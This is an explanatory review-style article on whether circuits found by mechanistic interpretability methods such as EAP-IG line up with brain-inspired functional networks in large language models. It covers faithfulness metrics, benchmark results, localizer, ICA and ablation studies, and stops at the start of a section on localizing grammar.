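# Do circuits and functional networks coincide inside large language models?

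## What the question asks

Large language models are neural networks that produce text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Training, rather than a programmer, sets their billions of internal numbers, so researchers have to work out which numbers matter for what. This work is called interpretability, and it has two ways of picking out parts of a model. Circuit analysis starts with one narrow task, such as choosing between "is" and "are", and looks for the small part of the model that causes the right answer. The other approach, which comes from neuroscience, starts with a whole ability, such as language or reasoning about other people, and looks for the units (whichever elements the analysis counts) that respond to that ability or serve it.

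The two methods rely on different evidence, so they won't necessarily identify the same parts of a model. Even if a model has something like a language area, the parts that produce "are" may lie outside it, though one might expect to find them there.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. It turns each token of the input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then changes that vector layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so the vector at the end of "The keys on the cabinet" can include the information that "keys" is plural. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of hidden numbers, increases some and decreases others, and converts the result back to the original size.

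These components do not pass their results down a line from one to the next. They share a running total, the residual stream. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, describe how it works: the stream starts out as the vector for the input, and each component takes the stream as its own input and adds its output back in. After the last layer the model converts the total into a score for every token it could produce next. So if z(u) stands for the output of component u, then

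input to component v = the sum of z(u) over every u that comes before v.

Because the total keeps every component's output, a head in layer 2 can feed directly into a head in layer 30. Such a direct connection is called an edge. A model with a thousand components has roughly half a million edges, so an analysis of edges can be much more detailed than an analysis of components. Researchers can also study neurons, which are single numbers inside a component, but they define them differently. Hanna and colleagues use the term for one dimension of a component's output vector, while *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) uses it for one of the hidden numbers inside an MLP block.

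### Circuits and functional networks

A circuit is a small subgraph of the model, generally no more than 5 percent of it, that produces the answer to one task. Hanna and colleagues illustrate this with subject-verb agreement, pairing the prompt "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", with "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The circuit for agreement is the smallest set of components and edges that still yields "are" for the first prompt when the researchers replace activations in the rest of the model with those from the second. Since nearly all of the model is then processing the singular prompt, the circuit must carry the information that makes the verb plural.

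A functional network is a set of units grouped by the ability they respond to or serve. The standard example is the human brain's language network, which neuroscientists find by comparing brain activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of nonwords. Such a comparison is called a localizer. Researchers can apply it quite easily to a language model by showing the model the same sentences and nonwords and noting which neurons respond differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues did this in 2025. Han and colleagues report that AlKhamissi's team found language-selective neurons and showed that these play a causal role in language tasks, but got mixed results when they extended the approach to reasoning.

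Each method could pick a unit that the other would miss. A language localizer would select a neuron that responds strongly to any well-formed sentence, singular or plural. But that neuron carries no information for choosing between "is" and "are", so the agreement circuit works without it. The localizer would miss an attention head that moves information from one word to a later one and is just as active on nonwords as on sentences. If that head moves information about the subject's number to the verb position, it is a necessary part of the agreement circuit.

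### Where functional networks come from

The idea that abilities have their own networks comes from brain imaging, and the best-studied case is language. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, describe a core network of frontal and temporal areas in the left hemisphere. According to them, these areas are strongly interconnected, respond selectively to language, work the same way whatever form it takes, and play a causal role in it.

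The brain's language network responds selectively to language. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) reviews scans in which the network responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code, listen to music or think about someone else's state of mind. Evidence also comes from patients with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all of their language to a stroke or a degenerative disease. Some of them can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect.

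Researchers have also found the language network by more than one method. In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, a 2026 study of 52 people, the contrast between sentences and nonwords picked out the same small volumes of brain whether participants read passively or answered hard questions about what they had read. According to *Potential language-specific brain network identified*, from the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, Cory Shain and Evelina Fedorenko located the network without any contrast, using the way activity rises and falls together across the brain, even in people at rest or doing a puzzle. These results are a good reason to think the network is more than a by-product of one experimental design.

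Three other networks matter for the comparison with language models:

- The multiple demand network takes its name from the many kinds of demanding task that engage it, among them logic, mathematics and reading computer code. Mahowald and colleagues note that the more damage patients have in these regions, the worse they score on standard tests of fluid intelligence.
- The theory of mind network responds when people work out what somebody else believes or wants. In *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* (2022), it followed stories rich in mental states and also silent films with the same sort of content, and followed a purely expository text only weakly.
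- The intuitive physics network, in frontal and parietal cortex, responds when people predict how objects will move, fall or support one another.

The third of these has the least settled borders. Han and colleagues treat it as a separate network, while Mahowald and colleagues include physical reasoning among the functions of the multiple demand network. A 2026 imaging study, *Distinct and shared neural resources between processing of dynamic physical objects*, supports a view between these two, since it found that the regions for physical reasoning overlap to some degree with those for spatial working memory. Where the borders appear also depends on how finely researchers look. Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, long seemed to serve both language and many other functions. In *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher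 (2012) examined people individually and found two sets of subregions there, one quite specific to language and the other engaged by many kinds of task.

Not all neuroscientists accept this picture, even for language. Forkel and Hagoort (2024), in *Redefining language networks*, call a single language network a misconception. They argue that language depends on interaction between many cortical and subcortical regions, and that understanding a remark often takes more than decoding it. Someone who says "It is cold in here" may want the window closed, and a listener needs the theory of mind network to understand that. They also criticise the localizer, which compares sentences with pronounceable nonwords. They say it reliably activates areas that process syntax but is less effective at finding areas that handle meaning. Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) published a letter in response to the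 review by Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, who replied.

This disagreement is partly about what counts as language. Fedorenko's side accepts that conversation needs social reasoning but assigns that work to a different network. The complaint about the localizer matters more here, because researchers have used the same contrast for language models. If the contrast misses part of what language involves in the brain, it may miss a similar part in a model.

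### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues used the brain findings to draw a distinction that applies to any user of language, human or machine. Formal linguistic competence is command of a language's form, which covers which strings could be words, how word parts combine, what words mean and how words make sentences. Choosing "are" over "is" in "The keys on the cabinet are mine" takes formal competence. Functional linguistic competence is the use of language for non-linguistic tasks, such as reasoning, drawing on knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation or understanding people. If two birds join three others on a branch, it takes functional competence to say "Now there are five" rather than "Now there are four", because both sentences are grammatical and only arithmetic rules out the second.

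"Formal" here means "to do with form", not "mechanistic" or "mathematical". A formal task is no closer to the model's machinery than a functional one, and mathematics and logic count as functional, although several of the papers in this area call them "formal reasoning". A functional network need not support functional competence. The language network, for example, supports formal competence.

Mahowald and colleagues treat some knowledge of meaning as formal and some as functional. They count the meanings of words and how they combine as formal, and general knowledge of the world as functional, partly because patients can lose one while keeping the other. People with semantic dementia can still speak while losing knowledge of facts such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, even when tested with pictures. Not everyone will find that division convincing, but *Large Language Models (2023)*, a paper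 on how to talk about what these systems understand, calls the broad distinction between formal and functional useful whether or not one accepts its grounding in the brain.

Mahowald and colleagues observed that language models had nearly mastered linguistic form in English, while their reasoning remained patchy. They speculated that a model that used language as people do would need, or at least benefit from, separate mechanisms for form and reasoning. Engineers could build in this separation, or it could emerge during training. Hanna and colleagues point out that if it has not emerged, new architectures or training methods may be needed to produce it. If it has emerged and models still reason worse than they write, then separation alone is not enough to fix their reasoning.

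### Two versions of the question

The direct version of the question is whether a circuit lies within a functional network in the same model. For example, a researcher could use a localizer to find the units that respond more to sentences than to nonwords, find the circuit for a language task such as agreement, and check whether the circuit lies within those units.

The indirect version compares circuits with one another, without a localizer, to test whether circuits for tasks of one kind resemble each other and differ from those for other kinds. Hanna and colleagues predict that if form and function are separate in a model, as they are in the brain, circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with each other and only slightly with circuits for functional tasks. Han and colleagues ask the same question about four domains (language, mathematical and logical reasoning, social reasoning,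 and physical reasoning), each matched to a brain network. This approach uses knowledge of the brain only to sort the tasks, and the sorting is partly guesswork. Han and colleagues say that many of their tasks have never been tested against brain responses, and that they assigned some of them based on the general character of the network.

An answer to one version of the question does not settle the other. If the circuits for agreement and plural endings both lie wholly inside a large language network but share no units, the direct test succeeds and the indirect test fails. The reverse can also happen. If all the language circuits share a set of units that respond equally to sentences and nonwords, the circuits will group by kind, but a localizer will find none of the shared units.

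The simplest answer is that circuits and networks coincide. A single circuit can hardly coincide with a whole network, since a circuit serves one task and a network serves a whole ability. The answer would have to mean either that the circuits for many language tasks together cover the language network and little else, or that these circuits all use much the same units.

A weaker possibility is nesting, in which each circuit lies inside the network for its ability but takes up only part of it, as in the example of the two corners. A researcher who knew the network would then know where to look for a circuit, but not which parts of the network belong to it.

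Circuits might instead cut across networks. The agreement circuit could draw some units from the language network, some from a set that responds to reasoning problems, and others from no network. Both groupings might still be real, just as hospital staff can be sorted by profession or by the patients they treat, but knowing one grouping would tell you little about the other.

The last possibility is that the shared parts are only the general-purpose ones. A circuit runs from the input to the answer, so it includes whatever the model needs to process any text. A localizer is designed to remove those parts. Hanna and colleagues draw a parallel with the brain, where the visual areas needed for reading are equally active for sentences and nonwords and so cancel out of the contrast. Two circuits can therefore overlap because both tasks involve language or only because both involve text, and the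 raw amount of overlap is the same either way. This is a real concern because in the models Hanna and colleagues studied, every MLP block belonged to every circuit, for both formal and functional tasks.

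## Circuits: subgraphs that produce one task's answer

To find a circuit, researchers first treat the model as a graph, with attention heads and MLP blocks as its nodes. The graph of GPT-2 small, the 2019 model they study most often, has 32,491 edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) defines a task's circuit as the minimal subgraph that connects the input to the output and is faithful, meaning that the model still does the task when every edge outside the subgraph is corrupted.

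Circuits are meant to be minimal, but a graph with 32,491 edges has 2^32,491 subsets of edges, so nobody can test them all to rule out a smaller circuit. In practice, researchers score the edges, keep those with the highest scores and test the resulting subgraph.

### From two prompts to a circuit

A task consists of pairs of prompts and a metric, m, that measures how strongly the model favours the right answer. In the agreement example, the prompt with "keys" is the clean one and the prompt with "key" is the corrupted one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* uses 2,000 such examples with varied sentence structures. Its metric is the total probability of verbs that agree with the clean subject minus the total probability of verbs that don't. m should therefore be high on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. Other tasks often use the logit difference, which is the difference between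 the model's raw scores for two answers before it converts them to probabilities.

The choice of corrupted prompt partly determines which task the circuit performs. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) makes this point with indirect object identification (IOI), a much-studied task in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing Mary over a random name rather than simply producing "Mary". In the agreement pair, only the subject's number differs, so the agreement circuit leaves out whatever leads the model to predict a verb next.

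Researchers then run the model on both prompts and record each component's output, z(u) on the clean prompt and z′(u) on the corrupted one. They can score an edge directly by activation patching, which means running the clean prompt again with the corrupted output sent along that one edge and measuring how far m falls. This takes a separate run for every edge, which is slow even in GPT-2 small.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates all these effects together:

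EAP score of edge (u, v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · ∇ᵥL(x)

Here x is the clean prompt and L = −m is the loss. The gradient ∇ᵥL(x) is the rate at which the loss changes as the input to v changes. Multiplying it by the difference between the corrupted and clean outputs estimates how much corrupting the edge would increase the loss. Scoring every edge takes only two forward passes and one backward pass.

The trouble is that EAP measures the gradient only at the clean prompt. If the model is so sure of "are" that small changes make no difference, the gradient there is close to zero. The edge then gets a score near zero, even if replacing its whole signal would turn "are" into "is". EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), the method that *Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced, averages the gradient over a series of blends between the two prompts:

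EAP-IG score of edge (u, v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · (1/K) Σ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/K)(x − x′)), summed over k = 1 to K

In this formula, x and x′ are the vectors of the two prompts, because the text itself can't be blended. Five steps (K = 5) work well enough. In an invented example, an edge carries a single number that is 2 higher on the corrupted prompt, and the gradients at the five blends are 0.5, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and, at the clean prompt itself, 0. EAP uses only the last gradient, so it gives the edge a score of 0. EAP-IG multiplies the difference of 2 by the average gradient, 0.44, which gives a score of 0.88.

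For agreement in GPT-2 small, the difference was large. EAP circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, because EAP had given too low a score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which is nearly essential to a faithful circuit. EAP-IG avoided this mistake. But on IOI, circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when edges were scored by logit difference, while circuits from activation patching quickly passed 0.8.

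Once every edge has a score, the simplest way to form a circuit is to keep the top n. Researchers who want the whole mechanism rank edges by absolute score, because some edges make the right answer less likely, and a circuit without them can do the task better than the full model. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov used greedy search instead, since it gave more faithful circuits. They then removed any component left with no incoming or no outgoing edge, because it could not carry information from the prompt to the answer.

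The last step is the test. The researchers run the clean prompt with this rule for every component v:

input to v = the sum, over every earlier u, of i(u, v) · z(u) + (1 − i(u, v)) · z′(u)

The switch i(u, v) is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 otherwise. In this run, z(u) is the output u computes from its own partly corrupted input, not the clean output saved earlier.

The resulting metric, m_C, means little by itself, since tasks have different scales. Normalized faithfulness compares it with the whole model's metric on the clean prompt, m, and on the corrupted prompt, m_0:

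F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

In an invented example, the logit difference is 4.0 on the clean prompt, −2.0 on the corrupted prompt and 3.1 for the circuit. This gives F = (3.1 + 2.0) / (4.0 + 2.0) = 5.1 / 6.0 = 0.85, so the circuit recovers 85 percent of the gap between the two prompts' logit differences.

F can fall below 0 or above 1, although it looks like a percentage. If the circuit scored 4.6 in the same example, F would be 1.1. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the ratio can also become very large when m and m_0 are close. Negative values occur in practice. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that EAP circuits for several versions of IOI in GPT-2 scored between −0.85 and 0.40 when tested on the same kind of prompt used to find them. A subgraph with a negative score favours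 the wrong answer more than the corrupted prompt does, so it doesn't explain how the model gets the answer right.

### Choosing the size

Once edges are ranked, researchers still have to choose how many to keep in the circuit. One way is to take the smallest circuit that reaches a threshold, such as F of at least 0.85. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* aims for this level with 1 to 2 percent of the edges, or roughly 325 to 650 in GPT-2 small. The other way is to fix the circuit's size in advance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* keeps 5 percent of edges in its main tables, or about 1,600 in the same model.

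The two rules can give quite different circuits from the same scores, because a threshold holds performance constant and lets size vary, while a fixed size does the reverse. Suppose the agreement task reaches 0.85 with 300 edges and a reasoning task needs 1,500. Under the threshold, the reasoning circuit is five times the size of the agreement circuit. With a fixed size of 500, the agreement circuit gains 200 edges that add little, and the reasoning circuit loses 1,000 of the edges it needs to reach 0.85. Circuit sizes did differ at the same threshold in the GPT-2 small experiments, where the circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems") was much larger than the others. Neither rule is wrong, but a reader needs to know which one a study used before interpreting the number of edges two circuits share.

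### Edges, components, neurons and features

The circuits described so far consist of edges, but circuits can also consist of other units. A component circuit lists whole attention heads and MLP blocks. It is easier to read but coarser, because including a head includes all its outgoing connections, even those the task doesn't use. Mueller and colleagues therefore count a component as all its outgoing edges when they measure circuit size. They define a neuron as one dimension of a component's output vector and count it as the matching fraction of those edges. In GPT-2 small, where the vector has 768 dimensions, a neuron counts as 1/768 of its component. If a study instead defines neurons as hidden MLP activations, its neuron circuits cannot include the attention heads that carry the information that "keys" is plural to the position where the model predicts the verb.

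The newest kind of circuit uses sparse features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that often corresponds to something a person can name, and researchers train a separate network to find these directions. Barez and colleagues describe Circuit Tracer, a 2025 method that replaces the model's MLP blocks with a network of these features and draws a graph of how the active ones influence each other. The graph is much easier to interpret than a list of heads, but it describes the computation on a single prompt, while the other circuits in this section describe a whole set of prompts. The graph may also show only part of the mechanism, because the replacement network only approximates the original.

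Studies also differ in which components they leave on and how they replace the outputs of the rest. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit, the one for IOI in GPT-2 small. It contains 26 attention heads and recovers 87 percent of the model's logit difference. The MLP blocks all stayed on during that test, so the figure does not mean that the 26 heads can do the task alone. The researchers replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over similar sentences, whereas EAP-IG studies usually use outputs from the corrupted prompt. Setting outputs to zero is simpler, but Hanna and colleagues (2026) warn that it can push a model into states it never normally enters, so performance may drop even if the unit had no part in the task.

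### How well the methods do

MIB, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares discovery methods on the same models and prompts. Its circuit track has four tasks (IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from a set called ARC) and four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. To avoid favouring any one circuit size, Mueller and colleagues measure F at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of edges to all of them. They turn the results into two scores:

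- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of F against size. Higher is better, so it rewards circuits that do the task well, even better than the model.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line F = 1. Zero is best, so it rewards circuits that behave like the model.

They also trained a small model to carry out a circuit they had specified in advance. For this model they know which edges are right, and they report the chance that a true edge gets a higher score than a false one. Guessing would give about 0.5. Some of their results:

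| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small (CMD) | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD) | Colour questions, Llama-3.1 8B (CMD) | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B (CMD) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Activation patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
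| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Component scores with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs, the version described above, did best on average, though plain EAP beat it on both Llama tasks in the table. Circuits of whole components did poorly, probably because each component adds so many edges. Activation patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, and worse than random on the known circuit, even though it is the exact measurement that EAP approximates. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that measuring edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many edges change together. The second explanation would also apply to EAP and EAP-IG.

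These CMD scores are weaker evidence about small circuits than they appear. The area covers every circuit size from zero to the whole model, so circuits with up to 5 percent of the edges have little effect on it. By the benchmark's formula, a method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 2 percent of edges and everything from 5 percent on would still score about 0.03. A score that low does rule out circuits that recover nothing at 5 percent, so the benchmark's result for EAP on IOI conflicts with the near-zero scores in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*. The two used different sets of prompts, but it isn't clear whether that explains the gap.

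A competition at the BlackboxNLP 2025 workshop used the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight methods from three teams in the circuit track. One team averaged the scores from several existing methods, and its best combination reached a CPR of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. Another team removed edges that helped on one sample of prompts but hurt on the next. This gave some of the best CMD scores, but it did worse than EAP-IG with blended inputs on the colour questions in Llama-3.1 (0.45 compared with 0.14). A third team scored entire paths from input to output, which worked on GPT-2 small (CMD 0.02) but failed on Qwen-2.5 (0.57).

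Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner. They list no scores on the known circuit for the new methods, so the gains are in faithfulness, not in finding edges known to be right. A CPR of 2.43 also means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than the full model did. Such circuits may be useful for some purposes, but they are a strange description of how the model works.

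### Beyond faithfulness

A faithful circuit is sufficient for its task, meaning that it can do the task with everything outside it corrupted. But it may not be necessary, because the model may be able to do the task without it. If a model has two identical routes from "keys" to "are" and needs only one, a circuit with one route is perfectly faithful, but removing it doesn't change the model's answer.

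Wang and colleagues found something close to this in GPT-2 small. Three heads in their circuit copy the right name to the output. When the researchers knocked out all three, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over the job. The team called these backup heads and added eight of them to the circuit. They also defined two further criteria. A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, backups included. To test this, they remove the same set of units R from the circuit C and from the whole model M, and check that the two still behave alike:

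|m(C without R) − m(M without R)| should be small for every R inside C

Wang and colleagues call a circuit minimal if each unit in it matters, at least once some of the others are removed. By this criterion, the complete circuit for "are", which contains both routes, is minimal because each route matters once the other is removed. The definition at the start of this section gives a different answer, the smallest faithful circuit, which has only one route.

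The paper's own circuit passed the minimality test, since every head changed the result by at least 1 percent of the original logit difference. It passed the completeness test when R was chosen at random but failed the hardest version. A deliberate search found choices of R for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference.

A list of top-scored neurons, in either sense of "neuron", does not automatically meet any of these criteria. If performance falls when researchers ablate the listed neurons, that is evidence that some of them are necessary, provided the drop is not an artifact of the ablation method. To show sufficiency, researchers would have to corrupt everything else and run the task on the listed neurons alone. Hanna and colleagues make the same distinction when they explain why they prefer circuits to older ways of locating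 abilities.

Some researchers describe circuits as both necessary and sufficient. Barez and colleagues more cautiously write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. Some evidence favours the stronger claim. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers found circuits for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, with F of at least 0.85. When they removed each circuit and ran EAP-IG again on what was left, they found no compact backup in any of the four models. They note that a backup could still exist if it is spread over many more edges or shows up only on other data.

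*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) explains why backups are easy to miss. It sorts the edges that enter a component into three kinds of logical gate. At an AND gate the component needs all of its inputs, at an OR gate it needs only one, and at an ADDER gate each input contributes its own share. The usual procedure starts from the clean prompt and corrupts one edge at a time. Corrupting one input to an OR gate has no effect because the other still works, so both look unimportant. According to the paper's analysis, methods that search over the edges or learn a mask over them usually pick up part of an OR gate, while EAP picks up none of it.

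To fix this, they also run the test in the other direction, starting from the corrupted prompt and restoring clean signals, so that restoring a single input is enough to switch on an OR gate. They tested this in GPT-2 small on IOI, a task about dates and a form of agreement ("Many girls insulted themselves"). Circuits from the combined method were about as faithful as ordinary circuits on IOI. Removing them did more harm on all three tasks than removing ordinary circuits of the same size, and the gap was widest for EAP. Inputs to an OR gate almost always came from components with the same function, which fits the idea that these components are backups.

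These results come from one small model, and the researchers acknowledge that other kinds of gate may exist. They also used plain EAP to represent gradient-based methods. EAP-IG might do better because its blended prompts weaken both inputs to an OR gate together, so the component should start to respond at some point along the way.

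## Functional networks: units grouped by ability

Researchers test a circuit by corrupting everything outside it and checking whether the model still does the task. They have no agreed test of this kind for functional networks. They have looked for these networks in language models by checking which units respond when the model uses an ability, which units are active together, and what goes wrong when particular units are removed. Each method defines a network differently and may select different units, even within one model, so the claim that a model has a language network means little unless we know which definition it uses.

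### Grouping units by what they respond to

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a localizer taken directly from brain imaging, where neuroscientists use it to find the language network in people. They gave 18 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, the same 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve nonwords. They defined a unit as one dimension of a transformer layer's output vector. LLaMA-3 8B has 32 layers, each with a 4,096-dimensional output, so it has 131,072 units.

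This unit differs from the neurons described so far because it is a dimension of the residual stream, the vector that leaves a layer. Unlike a dimension of a single component's output, a dimension of the stream combines contributions from many attention heads and MLP blocks. If the localizer selects dimension 700 after layer 20, it doesn't identify which of them produced the signal.

For each unit, the researchers measured the size of the activation at the last token of every string and compared the two conditions with Welch's t-test:

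t = (mean on sentences − mean on nonwords) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s² is the variance of the unit's activation within a condition and n is the number of strings per condition. If a unit averaged 3.0 on sentences and 2.0 on nonwords, with a standard deviation of 1 in both and 240 strings per condition, t would be about 11. With a standard deviation of 5, t would be only about 2.2. The language network is the set of units with the highest t. AlKhamissi and colleagues tried cutoffs from the top 0.125 percent of units to the top 1 percent.

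Every model has a top 1 percent, so this procedure returns a set of units whether or not the model has anything like a language network. The evidence for a network has to come from further tests. The main one was ablation, in ten of the models, with three random sets of units of the same size for comparison. The researchers scored the models on SyntaxGym and BLiMP, which test grammar, and on GLUE, a broader set of language tasks. The table gives the average of the three scores for four models and for all ten together:

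| Model | Intact | Top 0.125% ablated | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 75.8 | 69.3 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| Mean of ten models | 73.3 | 61.0 | 44.8 | 70.9 |

Removing 46 units from Gemma 2B at the smallest cutoff reduced its accuracy on BLiMP from 81 to 56 percent, where guessing would give 50. Removing 163 units from LLaMA-3.1 at the same cutoff lowered its average by less than two points. So if both models have a language network, the networks differ a good deal in size or in how much depends on their most selective units. Within GLUE, the damage was much greater for judging a sentence's acceptability or sentiment than for two tasks about what follows from a text. The researchers suggest that these inference tasks may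 rely on other units.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested the selected units on new material. The units' responses resembled those of the brain, which responds most strongly to sentences, less to scrambled words and to sentences with invented content words, and least to scrambled nonwords. The units also responded less to equations and computer code than to language. They predicted recordings from the human language network better than random units did, but only in small samples of units. The advantage was no longer significant with 0.5 or 1 percent of a model's units.

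The method worked less well for the other brain networks. For the multiple demand network, the researchers contrasted 100 hard sums, with numbers between 100 and 200, with 100 easy ones. For theory of mind, they used ten stories in which someone holds a false belief and ten in which a photograph, map or other record is out of date. They then ablated the top 1 percent of units in ten instruction-tuned models and tested each ability with one benchmark. They report specialized units for mathematics in three of the ten models and for theory of mind in four.

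Even those counts seem too high for mathematics. The researchers expected ablation to do more harm as questions got harder, and they name Phi-3.5 Mini as one of the models that showed this. But its accuracy fell by 14 points on the easiest questions and by less than 5 on the hardest. Scores on the hardest questions were already close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so they had little room to fall, and the test is uninformative and doesn't count as positive evidence. The results for theory of mind were somewhat better. In Mistral 7B, the ablation lowered accuracy on false-belief questions from 79 to 64 percent, while ablating random units lowered it to 70. In Qwen2.5 3B, however, the ablation lowered accuracy from 82 to 77 percent, while ablating random units lowered it to 47.

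### Grouping units by shared activity

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, did without a contrast. They used independent component analysis (ICA), a method that neuroscientists apply to brain scans to find regions whose activity rises and falls together. It works on the assumption that each recorded signal is a mixture of a few hidden signals, much as each microphone in a crowded room records a mixture of voices:

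X = AS

X holds the recorded activity of every neuron over time, S holds the hidden signals, and A holds the weights that determine how strongly each hidden signal drives each neuron. The researchers know only X. Their neurons are dimensions of the MLP blocks' output vectors, and "time" is the sequence of tokens in a text.

The algorithm first centres the recordings and rescales them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then searches for a weighted combination whose values are distributed as little like a bell curve as possible. A sum of independent signals is generally closer to a bell curve than the signals themselves, so moving away from the bell curve tends to undo the mixing. The algorithm repeats the search for further signals, keeping each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones, and then works back to the weights in A. The neurons with large weights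 for the same hidden signal make up a network.

Suppose neuron 1 follows 0.9·s₁, neuron 2 follows 0.8·s₁ + 0.1·s₂, and neuron 3 follows 0.6·s₁ + 0.7·s₂. With a cutoff of 0.5, all three neurons belong to the network for s₁, and only neuron 3 also belongs to the network for s₂. The calculation does not establish what either network is for.

Liu and colleagues ran this analysis on GPT-2, Qwen2.5 3B and ChatGLM3 6B, using news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and computer code. They extracted ten template networks for each model from a pooled set of texts, then looked for the same networks in individual texts. They counted two networks as the same if their intersection over union (the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either) exceeded 0.2, a threshold they chose partly because networks that meet it look similar to the eye. The threshold is lenient, since two networks of 100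 neurons each would pass if they shared 34.

Some templates turned up regularly. In Qwen, one had between 55 and 73 matches in each of the four kinds of text, while another had 64 matches in code and none elsewhere. The code network may be specialized, but the one that appears everywhere could just be general machinery for processing text.

Matches became much rarer in the larger models, though. The reported counts add up to 2,716 matches for GPT-2, 648 for Qwen and 19 for ChatGLM3. Liu and colleagues think that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components are too few to capture them in a short text. That may be right, but the counts would also fall if the larger models had fewer stable networks of this type.

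Liu and colleagues report that masking key networks, which typically contain less than 2 percent of the neurons, badly impaired the models, and that keeping less than a tenth of the MLP neurons was enough to match the original performance. The models therefore need some of these neurons, but these results don't show that a given network serves one ability, because a network could be active in every text and necessary for all of them.

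### Grouping units by what goes wrong without them

Neurologists have long inferred function from damage. They distinguish types of aphasia partly by patients' errors. People with Broca's aphasia typically speak haltingly and leave out grammatical words, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. A 2026 study applied this approach to language models by lesioning them and classifying the resulting errors as types of aphasia. By this definition, units belong to the same network if losing them leads to the same kind of failure, regardless of what they respond to.

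Very different problems can lower a model's score, so the kind of error matters. After AlKhamissi and colleagues removed 1 percent of Mistral's language-selective units, the model continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". That looks more like a general breakdown than a specific loss of grammar or vocabulary. When they ablated the theory of mind units in Phi-3.5, its accuracy on false-belief questions fell from 51 to 18 percent, while its accuracy on true-belief questions rose from 86 to 98 percent. Together, these changes suggest that the model had started to name the object's real location almost every time, whatever the character in the story could know. The false-belief score alone would have looked like evidence of a serious social deficit. Ablating random units had nearly the same effect on both scores.

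Defining the network by deficits can also leave out units that the other definitions would include. If a language unit had a good backup, as the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small do, it would respond to sentences and be active along with other language units, but removing it alone would cause no errors. Conversely, removing a unit that the model needs for reading any text would ruin its language, even if that unit's t in the localizer were about zero.

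### Localizing grammar

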